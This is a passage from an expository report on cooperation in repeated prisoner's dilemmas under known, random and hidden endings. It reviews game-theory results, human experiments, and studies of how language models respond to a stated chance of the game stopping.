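The last column reverses the usual pattern. In round one, the players expect less than one further round, so steady cooperation from the start is impossible. If the game reaches round two, their estimate is high enough to support cooperation, and it keeps rising. Defecting once and cooperating from then on is therefore an equilibrium. A player told nothing about the length may well have this kind of belief, since most people would assume that a game that has already lasted fifty rounds is one of the long ones.

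Cooperation can survive a rising chance of stopping, even though the expected future gets shorter with every round. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which a single payoff determines whether it does. The chance of another round starts high and falls towards 1/2 without reaching it, so the expected number of further rounds falls towards 1 but always stays above it. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets −3.

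If the temptation payoff is 4, a player needs to expect (4 − 2)/(2 − 0) = 1 further round, and she always does. If the decline is slow enough, the players can therefore sustain cooperation and every other outcome the folk theorem allows. If the temptation payoff is 5, she needs to expect 1.5 further rounds, and her estimate eventually drops below that permanently. Defection is certain from then on, and backward induction from that point makes mutual defection the only equilibrium outcome, however slow the decline and even though no round is ever sure to be the last. A commonly known bound is therefore sufficient but not necessary for cooperation to unravel. Benoît and Krishna concluded that knowing whether a game is finite or infinite is of limited use in working out what its players can sustain.

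Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied games in which the chance of another round falls towards zero. Cooperation then fails in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because the expected number of further rounds eventually falls below what the payoffs require. It may still be possible if players can vary how much they cooperate. For an important class of games, Bernheim and Dasgupta found the exact condition the sequence of chances must meet for players to do better than repeating the single-game equilibrium.

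Letting players cooperate by degrees helps when another round is unlikely. Suppose contributing an amount x costs a player x² and gives her partner x. If the chance of another round is only 1 per cent, two players can still each contribute 0.01. The contribution costs a player 0.0001, and her partner's future contributions, net of her own future costs, are worth about 0.0001 to her. Smaller contributions reduce the temptation to defect enough for even a small chance of meeting again to offset it. A game with only two moves doesn't allow this, because each player must cooperate fully or not at all.

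### What each player thinks the other believes

So far both players have held the same belief about the length of the game, and each has known that the other holds it. Hiding the number of rounds in a sealed envelope doesn't guarantee either condition. Suppose Anna expects ten more rounds but thinks Ben expects the game to stop at any moment. She then expects Ben to defect, so she has no reason to cooperate even though she expects a long game herself. To have a reason, she needs to expect enough further rounds, believe that Ben does too, and believe that he thinks she does.

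Not knowing the number of rounds can help or hinder cooperation. Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2007), in *Time to Defect*, designed a game in which each player privately receives a signal about the length. The two signals differ by a fixed number of rounds, and the higher one is the true length. Each player thinks her signal is equally likely to be the higher or the lower one.

If the signals differ by five, with Anna's at 10 and Ben's at 15, the game will last 15 rounds. Anna thinks it will last 10 or 15 rounds, and Ben thinks it will last 15 or 20. Both therefore know that it will end by round 20. But Ben thinks Anna's signal may be 20, in which case she would allow for a game of 25 rounds and think that Ben might be allowing for 30. Each step of this reasoning reaches a later round, so the players have no agreed last possible round. Bruttel and colleagues showed that cooperation up to the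 round each player perceives as the last is an equilibrium outcome of their game, as is constant defection. In their experiment, many players cooperated even beyond the round their own signal indicated.

Renault (1997), in *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games*, proved a more general result. Each player knows an upper bound on the number of rounds but thinks there is some chance that the other overestimates it. If many rounds remain and the players are patient enough, they can sustain any average payoffs that are better for both than a Nash equilibrium of the game played once.

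A player who knows her own last round may still cooperate in the round before it. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) gives a clear example. In its model, two partners each know when they themselves will leave but not when the other will, and the game ends when either one leaves. Working lowers a player's own payoff but raises her partner's by more. In the round before her last, Anna knows that she will shirk in the next one, but Ben doesn't. He probably has longer to go, so he will work in Anna's last round as long as she has given him no reason to stop. Anna therefore works now so that she can benefit from Ben's work in her last round.

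Salmi found that when the two departure dates are independent, cooperation requires exactly the same chance of another round as it would if neither partner knew her own date. The match is exact because, in her model, working lowers a player's own payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does. If both dates were public, cooperation would be impossible. A known end therefore harms cooperation mostly because the other player knows it too.

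Cooperation is harder to sustain if the dates probably coincide, because Anna must then suspect that her last round is also Ben's and that he will shirk in it whatever she does. If a player who works loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, the strategy of working until one's own last round fails once the chance of a shared date reaches a third. Salmi proved that cooperation can still survive at any chance short of certainty, as long as the game is likely to be long. Partners always work while their own date is far off, and start to choose at random between working and shirking as it gets close. When Ben works in a round in which he might have shirked, Anna gains some evidence that his date is later than hers, which keeps her willing to work.

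A variant with a single end date, which each player separately has some chance of learning, shows the size of the effect. Players who haven't learned the date go on cooperating with anyone who cooperates. Suppose the chance of learning it is 90 per cent, again with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. Under Salmi's conditions, an informed player then cooperates for certain until six rounds before the last, randomises in those six rounds and defects in the last. If the chance is 99 per cent, she starts to randomise twelve rounds before the last. Each time the chance that a player hasn't learned the date halves, randomising starts about two rounds earlier. In a game of a hundred rounds, a 1 per cent chance that the partner doesn't know the date is enough to sustain cooperation in the first 87.

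Salmi suggested that organisations may do less harm to cooperation by telling each worker privately about a coming break-up than by announcing it to everyone. For language-model agents, the same distinction depends on the wording of the prompt. Telling an agent "The game has ten rounds" informs only that agent, while telling it "Both players know that the game has ten rounds" is much closer to a public announcement. It is even closer when two copies of a model know they have received identical prompts.

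Not knowing the length may likewise help less if players are unaware that their partners don't know it either. In a later experiment, Bruttel and other colleagues let players choose not to learn how long their game would last. Pairs who didn't know the length avoided the usual drop in cooperation near the end. But their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the game, especially if they didn't know that their partner had also wanted to remain ignorant. The equilibrium theory doesn't predict this decline in the middle, though the decline fits the general point that a player needs some idea of what her partner expects.

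### How little uncertainty is enough

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*, established how small the departure from common knowledge can be. In his games the number of rounds, N, is random but has a finite average. His theorem limits the players' uncertainty in three ways:

- Each player always knows N to within K rounds, above or below.
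- With probability 1 − ε, the players know N exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to the order ε × N.
- The amount by which N departs from its average is exponentially small.

Knowledge is mutual to the first order if both players have it, to the second order if both also know that they both have it, and so on. Common knowledge is mutual to every order. With ε at 0.01 and a game of a thousand rounds, the players would know the exact length 99% of the time, and this knowledge would be mutual to the tenth order.

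Even so, Neyman proved that they can cooperate. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has subgame-perfect equilibria that come close to full cooperation, and in any repeated game the players can come close to any outcome in Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the folk theorem. An earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved this for Nash equilibrium, with players who always know the length to within a single round.

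Neyman's players almost always know the length exactly, yet they can cooperate in equilibrium, unlike the players in the game of 7 to 15 rounds, who faced nine possible lengths. The difference lies in what the players know about each other. In the 7-to-15 game, it is common knowledge that 15 is the limit. One of Neyman's players can also name a limit, since she knows the length to within K rounds. But she has to allow that the other player's limit is slightly higher, and that the other player in turn allows for hers being higher still. These possible limits rise without end, much as they do when two players have signals five rounds apart. If they stopped at some agreed number, the 7-to-15 argument would apply.

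Backward induction needs one more layer of belief for each round it goes back. Ten layers carry it about ten rounds back from the end of a thousand-round game and leave most of the game unaffected. This is only the intuition, and Neyman's proof must also construct strategies that remain in equilibrium near the end. But it explains why an organiser who wants cooperation gains nothing, in strict theory, by widening an announced range from 7–15 rounds to 7–1,500, and may gain a great deal from slight doubt about who has heard the announcement.

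The theorem is a limited guide to behaviour. Like the folk theorem, it does not show that players will find the cooperative equilibria, and it relies on players responding correctly to very remote possibilities. Salmi describes her own model as a simpler and more intuitive information structure that achieves the same result. It is easier to imagine a player who wonders whether her partner read the instructions than one who tracks knowledge to the order ε × N.

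### A known end and an unknown opponent

The result mentioned earlier, that a small doubt about the opponent can sustain cooperation until close to a known end, rests on similar reasoning. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) supposed that Ben assigns a small probability ε to Anna being able to play only tit-for-tat, though she can in fact play any strategy. They looked for sequential equilibria, in which every move must be the best one given what the player has learned from the game so far.

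Once Anna departs from tit-for-tat, Ben knows that she was never bound to it, and by backward induction both defect until the end. She can gain 2 points by exploiting him once, but she loses whatever cooperation the rest of the game would have brought. When enough rounds remain, even a small ε makes it worthwhile for Ben to cooperate until she first defects, as in the earlier calculation for a hundred rounds. Anna can foresee this, so she imitates tit-for-tat.

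Kreps and colleagues showed that, with the standard payoffs, Anna is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 2 + 6/ε rounds remain, where ε is Ben's doubt. That is 62 rounds if his doubt is 10 per cent and 602 if it is 1 per cent. This number does not depend on the length of the game, so the players defect in a smaller share of a longer game. Kreps and colleagues noted that the bound is loose and that defection may start with far fewer rounds left.

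Cooperation can be rational even when Ben has no real doubt about Anna. Kreps and colleagues also considered a case in which he knows that she is not a tit-for-tat player, but she isn't sure that he knows. She then imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he acts as if deceived because he does better that way. The example can be extended with further layers of uncertainty about what each player knows. Cooperation until near the end remains rational so long as it is not common knowledge that Anna is free to choose. Neyman later proved a very similar result about the number of rounds.

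Only some kinds of doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation. Kreps and colleagues replaced the tit-for-tat player with one who prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both still defect throughout. If both players' preferences are in doubt, some equilibria have cooperation until the last few rounds, but others do not. Benoît and Krishna showed that a small chance that each player is indifferent between all outcomes can support almost any result the folk theorem allows, good or bad. They needed this indifference only towards the end of the game, and they suggested calling it "senility" rather than irrationality.

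Benoît and Krishna also explained why uncertainty about the length and about the opponent have such similar effects. They divided a repeated game into a long first part and an end-game. If the end-game has only one equilibrium outcome, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a commonly known last round, the players have nothing to threaten each other with, and cooperation in the first part unravels. If the end-game has a better and a worse equilibrium for each player, and the gap between them is large enough, the threat of the worse one can sustain cooperation in the first part. Uncertainty about either the length or the opponent can create that gap.

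When players know which round is last but are unsure about their opponent, cooperation should break down shortly before the end. If the last round is hidden and players always expect enough future play to make cooperation worthwhile, this breakdown should not happen, because no round looks like the last one when they reach it.

Hiding the last round encourages cooperation only when a player's partner would otherwise reason backward from it. Suppose a player thinks her partner is running either grim trigger or constant defection, and that neither program takes account of the game's length. If she knows the game will last 11 rounds, she should start by cooperating when the chance of grim trigger is above 4.8 per cent. If she knows only that it will last between 7 and 15 rounds, the threshold is 5.2 per cent. Hiding the end makes cooperation very slightly less attractive to her because she can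 no longer time a last defection so well.

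## How people play under known, random and hidden endings

A high chance of another round (δ) leaves the last round uncertain and also makes the game longer on average. If people cooperate more when δ is higher, they may be responding to the uncertain end, as the theory supposes, or they may cooperate more in long games. Experimenters can tell these two explanations apart only by comparing games that are equally long but end in different ways.

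### Random and known endings of the same length

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared random and known endings in an experiment with 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the games continued. The probability of continuing was either 0.5 or 0.75, so games lasted an average of two or four rounds. In the other half, everyone knew the games would last exactly two or four rounds. Each person played up to ten games of each kind, never met the same partner twice and earned money in proportion to points. Every session also included one-round games as a baseline.

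The table shows the percentage of people who cooperated in each round. It leaves out the first three games of each kind, when people were still learning.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ending, δ = 0.75 | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Known horizon, four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| Random ending, δ = 0.5 | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Known horizon, two rounds | 13 | 7 | | |

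In round one, players whose game has a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round (δ = 0.75) expect three more rounds, as do players who know their game lasts four rounds. Expected length therefore can't explain why cooperation was 12 percentage points higher with the random ending. By round four, players with the random ending still expect three more rounds while the others expect none, and the gap was 24 points. In the last of the four known rounds, 11 per cent of players cooperated, about the same share as in single-round games.

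Overestimating how long the games would last probably doesn't explain why people cooperated more under the die. When Dal Bó checked this in a separate experiment, 93 per cent of participants estimated the average length correctly or too low.

Neither group behaved quite as the theory predicts. A third of people cooperated at the start of a four-round game with a known end. Fewer than half did so when δ was 0.75, even though steady cooperation could have been an equilibrium.

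Dal Bó also tested whether a small change in payoffs would matter. Steady cooperation could be an equilibrium only if δ was at least 0.54 with one payoff table and at least 0.45 with the other. When δ was 0.5, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first table and 19 per cent with the second. The risk-based threshold is 2/3 for both tables, so it cannot explain the difference.

Cooperation also depended on what people had just played. At a δ of 0.5, the cooperation rate was 15 per cent in sessions that started with single games and 38 per cent in sessions that started with a δ of 0.75.

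### A direct test of hiding the end

Dal Bó chose not to test a hidden horizon because an experimenter who conceals the game's length can't control what players believe about it, and the players don't know each other's beliefs. He mentions older market experiments that did conceal the length. In one, from 1963, Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel found some cooperation between two competing sellers but none among three.

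Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, compared all three kinds of ending. They recruited 80 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, and had ten pairs play one long game under each of four rules:

- **Known horizon:** the players knew that the game would last 22 rounds.
- **Hidden horizon:** the players knew only that it would last at least 22 rounds. It lasted 28.
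- **Random ending, low:** after round 22, the game continued with probability 1/6.
- **Random ending, high:** after round 22, the game continued with probability 5/6.

With the payoffs in this experiment, cooperation is worthwhile only if a player expects at least 0.44 further rounds. Under the low random ending, she expects only 0.2 once she reaches round 22, so in theory cooperation unravels from there back to the first round. Under the high random ending, she expects five, so cooperation can be worthwhile. For the hidden horizon, the prediction depends on when the players guess the game will end.

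The table gives cooperation rates in per cent. The last column is calculated from the rates Normann and Wallace reported with and without the final three rounds.

| | Rounds 1–22 | Rounds 1–19 | Rounds 20–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known horizon | 42 | 44 | 27 |
| Hidden horizon | 51 | 49 | 67 |
| Random ending, low | 60 | 62 | 48 |
| Random ending, high | 61 | 62 | 55 |

The overall differences were not statistically significant. Ten pairs is a small sample, and cooperation varied widely among them. Under the known horizon, three pairs cooperated almost throughout and three hardly cooperated at all. The two random endings produced nearly identical results, although theory allows cooperation under only one of them.

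In the last three rounds, cooperation dropped significantly when the players knew that round 22 was the last, but Normann and Wallace found no comparable drop under the other rules. Cooperation rose under the hidden horizon, even though the players knew that the game might stop at round 22. This is the most direct human evidence that concealing the length prevents a collapse near the end, but it comes from only twenty people.

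Dal Bó and Fréchette consider the lack of an overall difference uninformative because each person played only one game and had no chance to learn. Normann and Wallace similarly suggested in the published version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma experiment* (2012), that people may need to repeat the whole game before backward induction has much effect on how they play.

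### What practice changes

The first experiments with random endings also gave people little practice. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had participants play one game at each of several values of δ against a programmed opponent. First-round cooperation was 19 per cent when δ was about 0.1 and 36 per cent when it was about 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette used their collected data to estimate how people with more experience would have played with the same payoffs:

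| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Seventh game | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Fifteenth game | 20 | 50 | 81 |

Beginners barely respond to the chance of another round, but by the fifteenth game, raising that chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 quadruples cooperation. Practice also makes the risk-based threshold matter more. In the first game, 54 per cent of people cooperated in the first round if the game met that threshold, and 36 per cent if it did not. By the fifteenth game, the figures were 63 and 20 per cent.

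When people know which round is last, practice has a less obvious effect. In Dal Bó's four-round games, cooperation fell from 32 per cent in the first game to 21 per cent in the tenth. In longer games, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that cooperation broke down earlier as people gained experience, while James Andreoni and John Miller found in 1993 that the first defection came later.

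Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explained the disagreement. They reanalysed five earlier experiments, covering 340 people, and ran a new one in which students at New York University played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds. In the eight-round games with the milder temptation to defect, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 per cent as students played more games, while last-round cooperation fell. Cooperation in the second-to-last round rose briefly and then fell, and in the round before that it rose for longer before falling. Cooperation was therefore breaking down in progressively earlier rounds.

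Embrey and colleagues found that beginners often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settled on cooperating until some chosen round, provided their partner did too, and defecting from then on. This eliminated many early defections, so the average first defection came later. But if a partner plans to stop cooperating in round seven, the best reply is to stop in round six. Once people had adopted this kind of strategy, the round they chose moved earlier in every dataset in the study. A short experiment might therefore show only the initial rise in cooperation and miss the later decline.

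This resembles backward induction, except that people learn it slowly from experience, one step at a time. In the first few eight-round games, cooperation held up for six rounds before dropping sharply. Even in the last few, it held up for four or five. Embrey and colleagues simulated longer play with a learning model and found that cooperation might remain substantial for a very long time if the payoffs favoured it at the start.

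They also tested Nash's suggestion about the RAND trial that people cooperate in long games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. They compared an eight-round game with a strong temptation to defect and a four-round game with a weak one. In both, cooperating was the better bet only if a player thought there was at least about a 40 per cent chance that her partner was playing grim trigger. If the number of reasoning steps mattered in itself, people should have cooperated more in the eight-round game, but first-round cooperation was mostly between 40 and 60 per cent in both. At least for games of this length, a longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making successful cooperation worth more.

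Studies that vary the expected length in other ways have had conflicting results. Normann and Wallace (2012) reported that people cooperated more in games they expected to last longer. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of creating an indefinite horizon in the laboratory and estimated that people who expected longer interactions defected more and used grim trigger less, even when later payoffs carried the same weight.

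A known end does not always hurt cooperation, either. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues let players change their moves almost continuously instead of in separate rounds. Cooperation was easier to achieve and sustain with a fixed, known end than with a random one, and people put off their final defections as they gained experience. The known end probably did so little damage partly because players could respond almost at once, which left a defector very little time to profit. That doesn't explain why the random ending did worse. Many AI agents can also react very quickly, so results from games with slow, separate rounds may not carry over to them.

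### Playing against a known program

When two people play each other, a defection is hard to interpret because the player may have misjudged the value of later rounds, or judged it correctly but expected her partner to defect. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the second possibility by having people play against a computer program that always used grim trigger. They explained the program's rule, made everyone pass a quiz on it and showed the program's next move before each choice.

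With these payoffs, a person could maximize their expected score by cooperating in every round if δ was above 1/2 and defecting in every round if it was below. Participants knew δ for each of their 24 games. Duffy and colleagues tested 100 students online, 149 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 101 students in a laboratory, who mostly played games with a higher δ.

Only 2 of the online students, 1 of the workers and 3 of the laboratory students followed the rule in every round. One careless click among 48 or 99 choices was enough to fail this test, but even with one mistake allowed in every sixteen choices, only 5, 3 and 8 per cent of the three groups passed.

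The mistakes also lowered players' scores. Among the laboratory students, 86 per cent earned fewer points than they would have by cooperating in every round of every game, whatever the value of δ. More than half of each group cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which could only lose them points against grim trigger.

People cooperated more when δ, the chance of another round, was higher. The online students cooperated in 10 per cent of first rounds when δ was 0.1 and in 76 per cent when it was 0.7. For people playing each other, Duffy and colleagues calculated from Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates that the same increase in δ would raise cooperation from 16 to 63 per cent, even after 25 games. Doubt about the partner therefore seems to weaken people's response to δ. But the online students' cooperation rose gradually instead of jumping when δ reached 1/2. When δ was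 0.4, more than half of them cooperated, although defecting had the higher expected score.

### Guessing the last round

Most participants also started a game by cooperating and then defected in a later round, which made no sense under the rules because the program had given them no reason to switch. Among the online students, 78 per cent did this at least once, as did 69 per cent of the workers and 75 per cent of the laboratory students.

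Duffy and colleagues think many of these people were trying to guess the last round and defect in it. They call this "end-timing" and compare it to sniping in online auctions, where bidders wait until the final moments to bid. A player who guesses correctly gains from defecting because the program cannot retaliate.

A constant continuation probability δ gives a player no basis for guessing when the last round is near. When δ is 0.85, she can expect 5.7 more rounds after the present one, however many she has already played. Defecting gains her 45 points immediately but loses her 45 in each later round, for an expected later loss of about 255 points.

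In a laboratory game with a δ of 0.85, one student cooperated for five rounds and defected in the sixth, guessing it would be the last. It happened to be, so the guess gained the student 45 points. Two games later, with the same δ, the student again defected in round six. That game lasted 15 rounds, and the student earned 360 points fewer than steady cooperation would have brought.

Duffy and colleagues describe the mistake as a form of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an event becomes more likely the longer it has failed to happen. Practice did not correct it, as the online students switched from cooperation to lasting defection in 10 per cent of games in the first half of the experiment and 14 per cent in the second. Lucky guesses may have encouraged some of them. About one in six people in the first two groups matched or beat the total from ideal play without playing ideally. Nobody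 beat it in the laboratory group, where games were longer and varied more in length.

Some of these switches were probably not attempts at sniping. A few people changed their moves so often that they may have had no plan. Others may not have fully believed the stated rule. Participants know a session can't go on forever, and Selten and colleagues have argued that backward induction therefore applies even when an experimenter announces a random ending. Someone who is sure the experimenter will stop the game at a particular round is right to cooperate until then and defect in that round. Duffy and colleagues found more signs of sniping among people who did well on a test of reflective thinking, which suggests that sniping isn't just carelessness.

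Sniping may also affect how researchers should interpret experiments in which people play each other. In Dal Bó's games with a δ of 0.75, cooperation fell from 46 per cent in round one to 35 per cent in round four, although the expected number of remaining rounds was the same in both. Dal Bó attributed part of the decline to players punishing earlier defections, but some of it could equally have come from players defecting because they thought the end was near.

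People are a modest benchmark for AI agents. On average, they cooperate more when another round is more likely, but this response is weak until they have had practice. A language model reading the rules for the first time is in much the same position as a person playing a first game, so a weak response to δ, the chance of another round, would not set it apart from people. Timing a defection to a guessed last round would not set it apart either, because people also guess when the game will end, even when they know the exact chance that it will stop. When the horizon is hidden, they don't know that chance, and their guesses are likely to matter even more.

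## Whether language models respond to a stated chance of stopping

In theory, players should cooperate less as the stopping probability rises, and steady cooperation should disappear once δ, the probability of another round, falls below the threshold for grim trigger, which is 1/2 with the standard payoffs.

People follow this prediction loosely. Language-model agents are easier to test, because an experimenter can change one number in the prompt and nothing else, but it is harder to tell why they respond as they do. An agent that cooperates when δ is high may have worked out what the later rounds are worth, may be repeating advice from its training text that cooperation pays in repeated games, or may cooperate whatever δ is.

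### Tournaments with three stopping chances

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) entered language models in evolutionary tournaments, where successful strategies gain copies and unsuccessful ones lose them. Each tournament started with 24 agents: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten well-known strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Every agent played every other in each of five phases, for 276 matches per phase. For each move, the models received the standard payoffs, the stopping chance, the recent history of the match and an instruction to maximise their total score.

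After each phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated how many copies of each strategy should enter the next one:

new copies = old copies × (the strategy's score per move ÷ the average for all strategies)²

They rounded the result, then added copies of the best strategy or removed copies of the worst until there were 24 agents again. For example, a strategy with two copies that scored 20 per cent above average would get 2 × 1.44 = 2.88 copies, which rounds to three.

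The table shows how often the models cooperated, in per cent. Only the two newer models played with a 75 per cent chance of stopping.

| | 10% chance of stopping | 25% chance of stopping | 75% chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 77 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88 | 87 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63 | 47 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81 | 80 | |

A 75 per cent chance of stopping makes δ 0.25, far below the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected, while GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated. About three quarters of the moves in such short matches are opening moves, when an agent has no history to react to, so Gemini must have been responding mostly to the stated number when it defected. No copies of GPT-4o mini were left by the third phase. By the fifth, 16 of the 24 agents were copies of Gemini, and the other eight played a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection.

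The smaller changes in the table are harder to interpret because an agent's cooperation rate also depends on whom it plays and for how long. GPT-4o mini seems more cooperative at higher chances of stopping because it had fewer defections to retaliate against in very short matches. Its strategy hardly changed. At every chance of stopping, it cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, and between 15 and 19 per cent of the time after it had cooperated and the other agent had defected.

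The same caution applies to Gemini's fall from 85 to 77 per cent. After mutual cooperation, it still cooperated 98 per cent of the time when the stopping chance was 25 per cent, down from 99. But strategies that often defect, including one that moves at random, survived longer in that tournament, so Gemini met more defectors.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. They tested nothing between 25 and 75 per cent, so their results can't show whether Gemini switches to defection near the theoretical threshold of 50 per cent. GPT-4o mini made only 194 decisions in the 75 per cent tournament before it died out. All four models were small and inexpensive, and their makers have since replaced them.

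In the evolutionary tournament with the newer models and a 25 per cent stopping chance, no strategy gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that cooperation and exploitation balance at this stopping chance, but rounding is a simpler explanation. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12 per cent above average to gain one, or 13 per cent below average to lose one.

### What the written rationales show

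The models wrote a short rationale before each move, nearly 32,000 in all. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the rationales by whether they mentioned the number of rounds left or the chance of stopping. The two classifiers agreed 84 per cent of the time.

In the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of stopping, 146 of Gemini's 148 classified rationales mentioned the horizon, but only 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10 did. The gap was smaller at the other stopping chances. When the chance was 25 per cent, the Gemini models cooperated in 63 per cent of moves whose rationale mentioned the horizon and in 82 per cent of their other moves. The OpenAI models cooperated slightly more often when they mentioned it.

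In a game with a 75 per cent chance of stopping, Gemini wrote in one rationale that the expected length was four rounds. The correct figure is one and a third, and four would be right if the chance of stopping were 25 per cent. Gemini then chose to cooperate, citing tit-for-tat's good record in repeated games. This was the only one of the 146 rationales that ended in cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that Gemini would probably have defected if it had calculated correctly, so the written reasoning must have influenced the move.

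That is plausible, but a single case can't establish it. A model likely to defect might also be more likely to write about the game ending, which would produce the same correlation. Researchers could test this by changing the expected length in a rationale before the model gives its move. The mistaken rationale also combined a calculation with a lesson from the literature, so the two are hard to separate even in this case.

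GPT-4o mini's rationales show that a model can repeat the stated chance of stopping without using it. In one rationale, the model cited the 75 per cent chance of the game ending and then recommended cooperation because it "could foster trust".

Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue that the models weren't just recalling the literature, because models from different companies had presumably been trained on the same research on repeated games yet played differently, and no published work could have explained how to beat one another. But other differences in training could equally have given each model its own fixed tendency, so the differences in play are weaker evidence of calculation than Gemini's response to the stopping chance.

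### Asking for a whole strategy

A tournament does not show how a model would respond to a defection if the model meets only cooperators. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing each model in five situations: the first round, and a later round after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each model for a move 50 times in each situation.

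The prompt called the two moves L and R and didn't mention the prisoner's dilemma or cooperation. The models had to answer with a single letter and no explanation. If a model chose the cooperative letter in 25 of its 50 answers after mutual defection, Pal and colleagues recorded a 50 per cent chance of cooperating after that outcome. Five such percentages describe a complete strategy for a player who remembers only the previous round.

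This makes it possible to calculate how the strategy would do against any opponent, including ones the model never played. Pal and colleagues could also check whether two players using it would be in Nash equilibrium. This requires testing only the 32 strategies that give a definite answer in each of the five situations. If none of them earns more against the model's strategy than that strategy earns against itself, no other strategy does.

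The 50 answers are less informative than answers from 50 people would be. Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic, so the repetitions mostly measure how consistently a model responds to one wording. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so some could not write out a calculation, though GPT-5 could reason at length before answering.

### Five models at four stopping chances

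Pal and colleagues first told the models only that the interaction would last "several rounds". They then added a sentence giving the chance that it would end after each round: 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. The table shows the percentage of the time each model cooperated at these four chances, in that order. A single figure means the answer never changed. The table omits cases where the model had just cooperated with a defector, because every model then defected every time.

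| | First round | After mutual cooperation | After defecting on a cooperator | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98, 90, 60, 20 | 100, 100, 98, 88 | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 48, 64, 20, 12 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 34, 34, 60, 26 |
| GPT-5 | 100, 100, 100, 98 | 100 | 86, 84, 78, 18 | 100, 98, 100, 64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0, 4, 0, 0 |

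Claude and Llama played the same strategies whatever the stated chance of stopping. Claude played Forgiver, which defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. Llama played a version of grim trigger that also defects after its own defections. GPT-4o changed only its response to mutual defection, and not in any consistent direction.

Gemini responded most clearly, cooperating less often in the first round as the chance of stopping rose. GPT-5 kept cooperating in the first round, but became much less likely to restore cooperation after a defection when the chance of stopping reached 0.5. Theory predicts both changes, since there is less to gain from building or repairing cooperation when the game is likely to end soon.

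Pal and colleagues report a second set of percentages, which differs from the first for Gemini and GPT-4o. In the second set, Gemini's first-round cooperation falls from 98 to 46 per cent, rather than to 20 per cent. Cooperation falls in both sets, but the size of the fall is uncertain. GPT-4o's response to mutual defection shows no steady trend in either set.

None of these stopping chances is high enough to test the predicted collapse. The highest, 0.5, is exactly grim trigger's threshold, where cooperating and defecting earn the same. A player who knew that her partner was using grim trigger could therefore reasonably cooperate at all four. If she didn't know her partner's strategy, cooperating would be riskier at a stopping chance of 0.5, because cooperation is risk dominant only when δ is at least 3/5. Four of the five models still opened with cooperation at least 98 per cent of the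 time.

When Pal and colleagues told the models that there would be no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in all 50 trials and Gemini in 42, while Llama cooperated in all 50. Most of the models therefore distinguish a single game from a repeated one. Claude always cooperated when the chance of another round was 50 per cent. Either calculating the threshold or simply cooperating whenever a game might continue would produce this result.

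### Why the models that adjusted left equilibrium

Gemini and GPT-5 made the most sensible adjustments, but neither produced an equilibrium strategy at any of the four stopping chances. Llama, which hardly changed its answers, produced one at all four, and GPT-4o produced one at every chance except 0.5.

It is easiest to see why GPT-5 failed by looking at Claude's simpler strategy. A player who always defects against Forgiver earns 5 in round one, when Forgiver cooperates, and 1 in round two, when it retaliates. Since both players defected in round two, Forgiver cooperates again in round three, and she earns 5 again. Her payoffs keep alternating between 5 and 1, so she averages 3, the same as she would get from steady cooperation.

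In an endless game with no discounting, a player gains nothing by always defecting, because her payoffs alternate between 5 and 1 and average 3, the same as for cooperation. If the game might stop, she does better by defecting, because each 5 comes before the 1. With a chance δ of another round, she expects (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²) points from constant defection and 3/(1 − δ) from cooperation, and the first is larger whenever δ is below 1.

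| Chance of stopping | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from always defecting on Forgiver | Expected total from always defecting on grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 301 | 104 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 31.1 | 14 |
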